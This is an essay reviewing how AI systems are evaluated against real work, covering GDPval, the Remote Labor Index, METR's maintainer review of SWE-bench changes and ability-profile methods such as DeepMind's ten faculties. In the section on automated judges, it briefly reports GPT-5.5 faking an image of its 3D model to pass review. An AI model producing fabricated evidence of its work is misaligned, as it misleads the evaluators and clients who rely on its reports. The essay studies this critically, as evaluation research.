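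Work that loses on GDPval may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The score therefore measures how often a model matches an experienced professional, which is a stricter standard than whether an employer could use the result.

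### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects instead of having professionals write tasks. The researchers work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. They advertised on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to buy examples of past jobs, and paid $41 per project on average. Most of the final 240 projects came from Upwork. The collection includes product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web games.

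Each project includes the brief, the client's files and the work a professional delivered. Three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. Manus, the best AI agent at launch, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's experts did, but this is weak evidence that they can tell acceptable work from nearly acceptable work. Nearly every submission failed, and many were incomplete or wouldn't open, so the judges could agree even if they couldn't make that distinction. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the submissions improve.

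Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a top score of 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Some of the rise may come from the harness. Brand and Burnham say the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Better models must still account for part of the rise, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of harness. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

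| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, 3D models, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score after new harness and models | No comparable figure | 15.8% |

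GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use realistic paid work and compare AI with professionals. In February 2026, someone who read only the GDPval score could have concluded that AI was about to match professionals at most digital work, while someone who read only the Remote Labor Index score could have concluded that it could do almost none. Both conclusions treat "real work" as one distribution of tasks. The two samples differ in task length, output type and harness, and the scores alone don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between them.

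### How much work the samples cover

Both teams compared their tasks with an official or commercial list of work, which gives some measure of the mismatch. The 220 published GDPval tasks cover 26 (63%) of O*NET's 41 general work activities, such as analysing data, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific duties that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. The 63% figure is the relevant one if models do about equally well on all duties within an activity, but 220 tasks are too few to test whether they do.

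The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Before collecting anything, Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 categories that would be hard to test, including work that requires physical presence and work whose results take time to appear. They also left out tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve talking to a client or a team. The remaining projects closely match a random sample of Upwork jobs in length, but the excluded work may be difficult for other reasons. Brand and Burnham think the benchmark leans towards multimedia because results have to be judged by eye.

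Neither percentage measures how much of the economy is missing, because a category may be large or small. GDPval also has five published tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it, so its average is not the success rate on a random hour of American office work. A user could reweight the occupations by employment. But with only five tasks each, the standard error for one occupation could be as large as 22 percentage points, so the breakdown by occupation is only a rough guide.

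Larger samples of tasks would help. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their sample represents that part of work rather than whole jobs.

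Researchers also disagree about which work a benchmark should copy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that sampling by share of GDP or by O*NET occupation is a mistake. They expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so their benchmark covers those and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable choice for an investor, but it replaces a sample of present work with a forecast about where AI will be valuable. An insurer would learn little from the best model's score of 12%.

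OpenAI faced a similar choice when it built its benchmark of everyday tasks, described in HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. It started with national surveys of how people spend their time, but sleeping and eating take up much of the day and AI can't do either. It then surveyed about 4,000 ChatGPT users on what they wished an assistant could do, and about 100 wrote tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score of 80% therefore measures how well it gives the help people say they want, which may differ from the help they ask for.

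### When the task arrives without its context

A benchmark can have the right tasks in the right proportions and still present them under conditions that differ from real work. GDPval's requests contain nearly everything the model needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants and which file is current. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing hints from the prompts, such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem, which shortened them to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

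APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work that Brand and Burnham also review, addresses part of this problem by putting the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, including half-finished projects. The best model in February 2026 scored 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, although the tasks take people only about two hours. The irrelevant files may explain some of that gap, but the benchmark's creators also used language models to make the tasks harder. The added difficulty makes the benchmark better at separating strong models but possibly less like ordinary work.

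*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a randomised trial of medical advice, shows how large the effect of missing context can be. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

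| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition when they received the whole description. In conversation, they had only what participants typed, which often left out important details. The models also mentioned relevant conditions that participants left out of their final answers. The benchmark version of the task therefore didn't test whether a model could get the relevant facts from someone who doesn't know which ones matter, or give advice that the person would understand and use.

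The drop is much larger for naming conditions than for choosing what to do. The models alone were only moderately good at choosing what to do, so their scores had less room to fall. The second row is probably more important to someone deciding whether to offer such a service to the public, and even a perfect conversation would have left many wrong answers there.

The trial doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to the participants. Developers need to know this, because better questions from the model and clearer summaries would solve different parts of the problem, but a health service can see without it that these systems gave the public no measurable help. The participants were also acting out written cases, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models date from 2024, so the figures are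 no guide to current ones. There is still reason to test with people, because Bean and his co-authors found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

### When the marking differs from real acceptance

The insurer's forecast also assumes that its staff mark the answers as customers would. Software benchmarks usually replace human judgement with automatic tests that run the new code and check that it behaves correctly. People who maintain a project also want code that is easy to read and build on, because they will work with it for years.

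METR compared automated tests with manual code review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written. When METR reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to merge as it stood. Even code that worked had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation or untidy structure.

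Eighteen tasks and one model are a small sample for any general figure. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is more informative. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had previously been accepted into the project. This shows how much reviewers' standards vary, even for sound work. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

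OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions, while METR found tests that accept solutions the maintainers don't want. These errors don't usefully cancel out, because the first concerns whether code works and the second whether it is fit to keep. METR also warns against reading its result as a limit on what the agents can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. An agent that can fix its code after one round of comments may be nearly as useful as one that gets it right the first time.

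Replacing human judges with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem, at least for complex work. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched that of human judges. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge will miss if it doesn't open the model itself. The automated judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could be used to tell which of two agents is better, but not to measure how much work either can take over.

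### What a representative score can be used for

When the tasks, conditions and marking do match, a success rate leads directly to a practical decision. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if a professional asks the model first, reviews the result and does the work alone if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

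Here w is the chance that the model's work is better than the professional's. On the 220 published tasks, professionals took 404 minutes on average and reviews took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional and had a w of 39%, so the expected time is 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the work would take longer than without a model. At GPT-5's speed, the method saves time only when w is above about 28%.

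This estimate is rough because it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes and assumes the professional starts again even when the model's work needs only small corrections. It also uses averages, though a professional who could tell in advance which tasks suit the model would save more. Still, an employer could not get such an estimate from any score for "reasoning" without a good deal of further theory.

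### What a representative score can't explain

If the insurer's model fails 20% of letters, the score doesn't show why. Real tasks combine abilities, and a representative sample keeps the usual combinations, so a failure could have several causes. In the first Remote Labor Index results, 45.6% of the submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupt files, with some submissions in more than one group. These categories describe the flaws in the work but don't identify their causes. A video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes could result from poor planning, a misread brief or a video tool that makes only short clips.

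Mazeika and colleagues suggest that many failures came from agents' inability to check their own work, especially when it was visual. This seems plausible but needs an experiment. Patwardhan and colleagues ran one that partly tests this, in which they told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Stray black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 points. So GPT-5 was already able to see and avoid some of its formatting errors. The instructions also covered other things, such as fonts and length, so the 5-point rise doesn't measure the effect of checking alone.

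Defenders of representative tests can fairly reply that evaluators are free to change one condition of a realistic task, as in the experiment on GPT-5 and the one with shorter prompts. This works for demands that an evaluator can add or remove from outside the task, but it works less well for separating legal knowledge from reasoning in a contract review, for example, because reviewing a contract without legal knowledge is a different job.

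A random sample is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice on one task in 1,000, a random set of 220 tasks has about an 80% chance of containing no such task. An evaluator who cares about that failure has to look for it deliberately, which makes the test unrepresentative of real work.

### When the sample goes out of date

A forecast based on past work holds only while new work resembles it. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has already passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still to come. A model that can look up what happened has an easier task than the professional had.

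The larger changes may come from AI itself. Once a system can handle routine letters, people may stop sending those to staff and start giving the system harder ones. Its success rate could then fall even though it is as good as before. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects combine skills in new ways and have larger budgets. The Remote Labor Index draws on projects from before much of this shift. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's finding that active business users sent its most advanced models 3.5 times as many requests per week in November 2026 as in April. It would be surprising if every kind of request had grown in proportion, though the increase alone doesn't prove that the mix changed.

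The usual remedy is to draw a new sample of tasks at intervals. This keeps the forecast current but makes progress harder to measure, since a year-to-year rise in scores could come from a better model or easier tasks. An evaluator can keep a fixed set for comparing models and a fresh one for forecasting, but this roughly doubles the cost, which is considerable when each expert review takes over an hour.

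### Choosing between representative and isolating tests

By contrast, tests that isolate one ability can reveal weaknesses that should remain useful to know about when the workload changes, but a high score on one of them doesn't by itself predict how well a model will handle anyone's workload. In the medical trial, for example, the models' knowledge was close to perfect by one measure, yet the people who relied on it gained nothing.

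In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) claims that common benchmarks are also a poor guide to how models rank on routine office work. He tested 35 model configurations on tasks such as searching files and querying databases, and found that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. Roig works for a company that sells AI to businesses, and he wrote the 19 question types himself rather than sampling them from a firm's records. His results therefore show that rankings can change on simple office tasks, but not how they would change in a particular office.

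Supporters of isolating tests answer that representative ones have the same problem of transfer. A score from one insurer's letters may not carry over to another insurer, let alone to a law firm, and each new user would need a new sample. If an evaluator knew a system's abilities and the demands of each job, one set of measurements could serve them all. That is a strong argument if the abilities can be measured well enough and the rule for combining them is known. (The attempts to match ability profiles to jobs are the subject of the next section.)

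Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a large set of tests to isolate ten mental faculties, such as memory and attention. They say these tests complement trials of a system in its intended use but can't replace them. In their view, the tests explain failures and guide improvements, while the trials inform deployment decisions and forecasts of economic effects.

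This division seems right for most cases. The insurer should test on its own letters, under its own conditions, because it has one workload and can sample it. A national statistics office that wants to know how much office work AI could do needs a broad sample of occupations, weighted by employment. The developer of the insurer's model should use isolating tests to decide what to fix, then rerun the letters to see whether the fix helped.

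Choosing the mix of test tasks is harder when no workload exists yet. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or a company planning a new kind of service, has no past tasks to sample. It can invent realistic ones, as GDPval's professionals did, but nobody can check whether their proportions match real use. In such cases it is hard to avoid making a claim about abilities, and the evaluator needs more evidence for that claim than tasks that look realistic.

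## Attempts to measure abilities separately

An evaluator who has no past workload to sample can try to estimate a model's abilities instead. Some researchers write tests that depend as much as possible on one ability and as little as possible on the others. Others take results on ordinary mixed tasks and work out statistically which abilities would explain them. Both methods aim to produce an ability profile, which is a separate estimate of each of a system's abilities.

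A profile takes far more work than an average score, so it should also be more useful. *Just aware enough* proposes profiles for systems as different as delivery robots and language models, and one of its four requirements is that they predict task performance. That is a sensible standard for any profile, and the average score is the obvious baseline.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 is a detailed plan for tests that isolate individual abilities. In it, Burnell and colleagues use research from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table combine several of the others.

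| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in text, images and sounds |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
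| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexible thinking |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it |

Most faculties have several parts. Memory covers facts, events, skills, remembering to do something later, and forgetting what is out of date. Burnell and colleagues separate memory from learning by how a system fails. A system that can recall old facts but cannot update them has a fault in learning, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a fault in memory.

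Each task in the plan should target one ability, and the tasks for a faculty should vary in format and in how hard people find them. The evaluators keep the items private to prevent contamination, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. These people should be representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people in the sample that it outperforms.

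This specifies which people the AI is compared with, which claims about "human level" often leave out. But a percentile doesn't measure how much ability a system has. Suppose a task is so easy that 95% of people get all 20 items right. A system that gets 19 right outperforms at most 5% of them, even though it missed only one item. If people's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20, the same score would beat about 90% of them. A very low percentile can therefore reflect a weakness that matters little in practice. Burnell and colleagues recommend including harder tasks, which helps, but adults may differ little in some abilities however hard the tasks are.

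The plan also needs a single score for each faculty. The simplest method is to combine the results of all the faculty's tasks, but then the score again depends on the mix of tasks, such as how many memory tasks involve facts and how many involve events. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory could do better. So far, their published profiles are of three hypothetical systems.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

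Burnell and colleagues think good benchmarks already exist for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving. They see the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill these gaps, they launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, with a track for each of the five faculties. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design benchmarks and try them on leading models. The top two entries in each track would win $10,000 each, and the best four overall $25,000 each. The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

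The competition produced new benchmarks. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), for example, is an entrant's account of a benchmark for the executive functions track. The quality of the winners is harder to judge. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, a post on the software tools blog nocode.tech, reports that one of the $25,000 prizes went to an entry that people called "blatant AI slop". The claim is unconfirmed, and an AI-written benchmark could still be good.

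Winning a prize is weak evidence that a benchmark isolates the faculty it is meant to measure. A month is enough time to write items and run some models on them, but hardly enough to test a representative sample of people and rule out other explanations for the scores.

### A list of abilities from human test scores

Hendrycks and others (2025) take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based mainly on correlations between people's scores on many mental tests. The theory groups many narrower skills under broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory. It gives evaluators a well-studied list and decades of experience in testing each ability. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and others, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

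A more basic problem is that the theory describes how people differ from one another, and skills that go together in people need not go together in machines. For example, people who write fluent essays can usually spell, but language models have had trouble with spelling because they read text in fragments instead of letters. Ilić and Gignac grouped tests of language models by broad human abilities and could not get an acceptable fit. Their result is a reason to check the grouping before using it to score AI, though one study with twelve tests does not rule the theory out.

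DeepMind's list depends less on correlations because it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, but it is still a list of human faculties. Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. They give the example of perception with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

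### Why no task is pure

Psychologists use the term "task impurity" for the fact that no task requires only one ability. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink's colour. The test is supposed to measure how well people suppress the habit of reading the word, but the score also depends on colour vision, speech and reading. A poor reader may do well because they have less of a habit to suppress.

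*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's account of a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives an example from research on infants. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers disagreed and suggested that the babies might know the toy still exists but forget about it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

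The usual remedy is to test each ability with several different tasks. Suppose half of the variance in each task's scores comes from reasoning and half from other demands. The scores on one task then correlate with reasoning at 0.71. If the other demands are unrelated across tasks, their effects partly cancel out when scores are averaged, and the average of five tasks correlates with reasoning at 0.91.

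Averaging several tasks works less well when the tasks share an unwanted demand. If half of the extra variance comes from reading, which every task requires, the average of five tasks correlates with reasoning at only 0.79, and adding more tasks of this kind cannot raise the correlation above 0.82. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tasks with different structures and formats, such as images as well as text, and open answers as well as multiple choice.

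### Control conditions

Another remedy is to add control conditions, which test rival explanations for a result. Mitchell uses the case of Clever Hans, a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. He could do it without his trainer, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had learned to tell from people's expressions when to stop tapping.

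Another of Mitchell's examples shows that control conditions can take years to settle a question. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced only in the helping scenes, when it reached the top of the hill. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the infants preferred the pusher. When the climber bounced in both, the infants chose each puppet about equally often.

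The original study's first author replied in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024, researchers repeated the original study in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper. By then, researchers had worked on this one claim about one ability for 17 years. Infants are much the same from one decade to the next, but developers replace AI models within months, so a model may be obsolete before researchers agree on what it can do. The better tests that come out of such a dispute remain useful as long as developers do not train models on them.

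### Tests written for people

Even a test that works well for people may measure something else in a machine. Sühr and colleagues compare this to a heart-rate monitor that may show a number when attached to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse.

Sühr and colleagues' main example is a personality questionnaire. Each question has answers from 1 to 5, and people's average scores on the five traits it covers range from 2.89 to 3.66. For each trait, the questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", which it scores in reverse. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore averages 3 on each trait. If it always strongly agrees, for example, it gets a 5 for "I am outgoing" and a 1 for "I am quiet". A model with no personality can therefore score close to the human average, and Sühr and colleagues think some fairly large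 models do this.

Mitchell gives an example from reasoning: if the string abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? A 2023 study reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did better than people on most of the study's tests of such analogies. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and told both the people and the models the new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Success on the original items was therefore better evidence of a general skill in people than in those models. The models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

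Sühr and colleagues explain the general problem with a formula:

score on an item = starting level + loading × trait + error

The loading is how strongly scores on an item depend on the trait, as in factor analysis. Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each possible score on the item. If a familiar format gives models a higher starting level, they will seem better at reasoning than people who reason equally well. If the loading is zero for models, their scores on the item contain no information about their reasoning.

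Researchers can check for this by estimating the starting levels and loadings separately for people and for models. That requires a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what that would be. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of the same few. A model's percentile relative to people is easy to calculate, but interpreting it as a comparison of abilities requires evidence from this check.

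The answer key can also be a problem, especially for social tests. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding. On average, their answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because people answered on sliders rather than choosing an option. Still, a high percentile on a benchmark with such a key could mean that a system agrees with the benchmark's creators, not that it understands people well.

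### What a system achieves and how it does so

Burnell and colleagues partly avoid these difficulties by defining each faculty by what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. On this view, a system that makes good plans can plan, even if it does so differently from a person.

This is a good answer for many purposes. Someone who needs a plan has little reason to care how the system made it. But an evaluator sees only some of the system's work, and how the system produced that work can affect whether its success carries over to other tasks. Judged only by his answers, the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic, but he answered correctly only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The definition is therefore only as good as the range of conditions in the test, so the test needs private items and varied formats.

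Burnell and colleagues also sometimes depart from their own rule. They write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a judgement about how a system gets its answers. Tools cause a similar problem, because if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory. They suggest at least giving people the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but then the test doesn't measure people's memory either.

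### Working backwards from mixed tasks

An evaluator can use statistical inference to estimate separate abilities without tasks that each test only one. Burden and others developed a method called measurement layouts, which starts from a record of which items a system got right and ratings of what each item demands. The evaluator assumes a rule for how abilities and demands combine to give the chance of success, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which abilities would best explain the results.

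They also call this Bayesian triangulation, because combining results from items with different demands narrows down the possible explanations. Suppose a system's reading and arithmetic can each be strong or weak, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. The system has a 90% chance of succeeding on an item if it is strong in everything the item requires, and a 20% chance otherwise. The table shows how likely each combination is after each of three results.

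| Reading and arithmetic | At first | Fails an item that requires both | Passes a reading item | Fails an arithmetic item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 25% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Only reading strong | 25% | 32% | 64% | 79% |
| Only arithmetic strong | 25% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Both weak | 25% | 32% | 14% | 18% |

After the first failure, three explanations are equally likely. The next two results make weak arithmetic the most likely cause. This example uses two simple items. With enough data, the same calculation works even when every item requires several abilities, provided the items' demands on those abilities vary independently enough. Evaluators can therefore reuse existing benchmarks instead of writing new ones.

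The drawback is that the result depends on the ratings and the assumed rule. If the system had solved the last item but put its answer in the wrong format, the calculation would still have counted this as an arithmetic failure.

Prunty and colleagues apply this method with graded abilities and demands. They combine an item's K margins (ability minus demand, written m) with the halfway rule from the earlier section:

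z = α − ln[(e^−m₁ + e^−m₂ + … + e^−mₖ)/K]

Here α is a baseline shared by every system, and the logistic curve turns z into a chance of success. A large negative margin makes its term very big, so one serious weakness can sharply lower the forecast. Each ability gets a range of plausible values, which is wider where the items provide little evidence.

### From eighteen abilities to eight

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities that matter in ordinary work. Some are so basic that employers never test people for them, such as knowing that a box still exists when it is out of sight. Employers cannot assume that an AI system has these abilities.

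GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated the demands of items from 22 benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5. Their ratings had almost no correlation for attention with inhibitory control or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities. This was reasonable, but it means their profiles do not measure attention, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce.

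For the other sixteen abilities, the correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The lower correlations are weak, although the models were at most one level apart on at least 74% of items. Prunty and colleagues then merged the sixteen into eight because high demands for some abilities tended to occur in the same items. They note that abilities can occur together in these items without being similar. The eight groups therefore depend partly on which benchmarks were used.

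### An ability that every item requires

Language is a good test of the method because every item requires it. About 15% of the items require it at level 1, 82% at level 2 and 3% at level 3. There are no items without language for comparison, and almost none in which the language is hard, so it is difficult to tell whether a failure came from weak language or from another ability.

Prunty and colleagues tested this on their twenty simulated systems. When abilities could fully compensate for one another, the estimated levels of language ability correlated with the true levels at 0.67. Under the halfway rule, the correlation was 0.90, probably because weak language then lowers the score even when every other ability is strong. With full compensation, other strong abilities can keep the score high despite weak language.

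So researchers can estimate an ability that every item requires at a low level, but only if a weakness in that ability actually holds a system back. The simulation is circular, as noted earlier, so the 0.90 does not show that real systems behave this way. The choice of rule also lowered the correlation for instrumental reasoning, which concerns how to use actions and objects to reach a goal, from 0.89 to 0.76.

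Real systems are also likely to be harder to tell apart than the simulated ones, which varied widely in language ability. If real systems varied half as much and the errors in the estimates stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to about 0.72. These items also cannot show much about demanding language, however well the method works. They might reveal that a system has trouble following simple instructions, but not whether it can follow a dense legal argument.

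### Six AI systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled three of Google's Gemini models and three smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). The table gives averages over all six.

| Ability | Items that require it | Accuracy on those items | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
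| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Nearly every item requires semantic memory, language and instrumental reasoning, so the accuracies for all three are almost the same and close to the systems' overall score. Yet the estimated abilities range from 1.22 to 5.59. This difference comes entirely from how success changes as the demand ratings rise, interpreted through the assumed rule. If the ratings and the rule are right, the method has found differences that an average could never show, but otherwise those differences may not exist.

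Prunty and colleagues conclude that these systems are strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. This may be true, but comparing estimates for different abilities is risky because, as the researchers acknowledge, a demand of 4 on one scale need not equal a demand of 4 on another. If the people who wrote the rubric for object permanence had set its levels differently, the estimate of 0.29 would be different too. The three abilities with the lowest estimates are also among the hardest to separate from the others.

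Comparing different systems on the same ability is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next best system scored 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. If the estimates are right, this might help a buyer choose a system for work that involves a lot of planning.

Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems. Zhou and colleagues' checks on GPT-4o suggest that this overlap need not distort the results much, and averaging its ratings with GPT-4o's should also reduce any distortion.

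### What 410 employees said about their work

To match the profiles to jobs, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields, including warehouse work, administration and customer service. They kept 410 of the 539 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they then imagined building a "robot helper", chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. Prunty and colleagues used these points to calculate a weighted geometric mean of each system's abilities, which they call its suitability for the activity. A weak ability lowers a geometric mean somewhat more than it would lower an ordinary average.

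Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The order of the other four systems changed little, mostly in social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up. Employees gave most of their points to planning, language and several kinds of memory whatever the activity, so the weights were similar. Ranking these six systems by the profiles and the survey therefore gives almost the same choice as a simple average of the eight estimates.

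Most office work may draw on the same few abilities, but the survey may exaggerate this. People notice when they are planning but rarely notice that they are keeping track of hidden objects, and each person could choose only five abilities. Respondents also rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. A receptionist might give language 40 of the 100 points although the job requires only simple language. The scores therefore cannot give a system's chance of success, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out.

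Another problem, which better ratings would not solve, is that employees describe what a task requires of a person, while an AI system may do it another way. In programming, for example, Prunty and colleagues note that people rely heavily on planning, while AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. Researchers can find out where these descriptions are misleading only by comparing the forecasts with what happens when companies use the systems.

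### Do profiles predict better than an average score?

Nobody knows yet whether the abilities in DeepMind's framework predict how well a system handles practical tasks. Burnell and colleagues have good reasons to expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, or one that misreads people to struggle when dealing with customers, but they say researchers still have to show these connections with evidence.

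Prunty and colleagues have tested prediction only in simulation, where the systems' true and estimated suitability had a rank correlation of 0.91. This test was also circular. The researchers have not compared the estimated suitability of the six real systems with how well those systems do the work.

The closest evidence from real results comes from Zhou and colleagues. Their formula, based on 18 estimated abilities, was much better than a model's average score at predicting which items the model would get right, but only slightly better than a single difficulty rating for each item.

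The average is harder to improve on when the goal is to rank systems. Sühr and colleagues describe Hardt's argument that the order of models on one benchmark often holds on others. When Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and another image benchmark, the models' accuracies changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a strength of benchmarks, but only if the models had the same training data. Commercial language models seldom meet that condition, so their order may be less stable.

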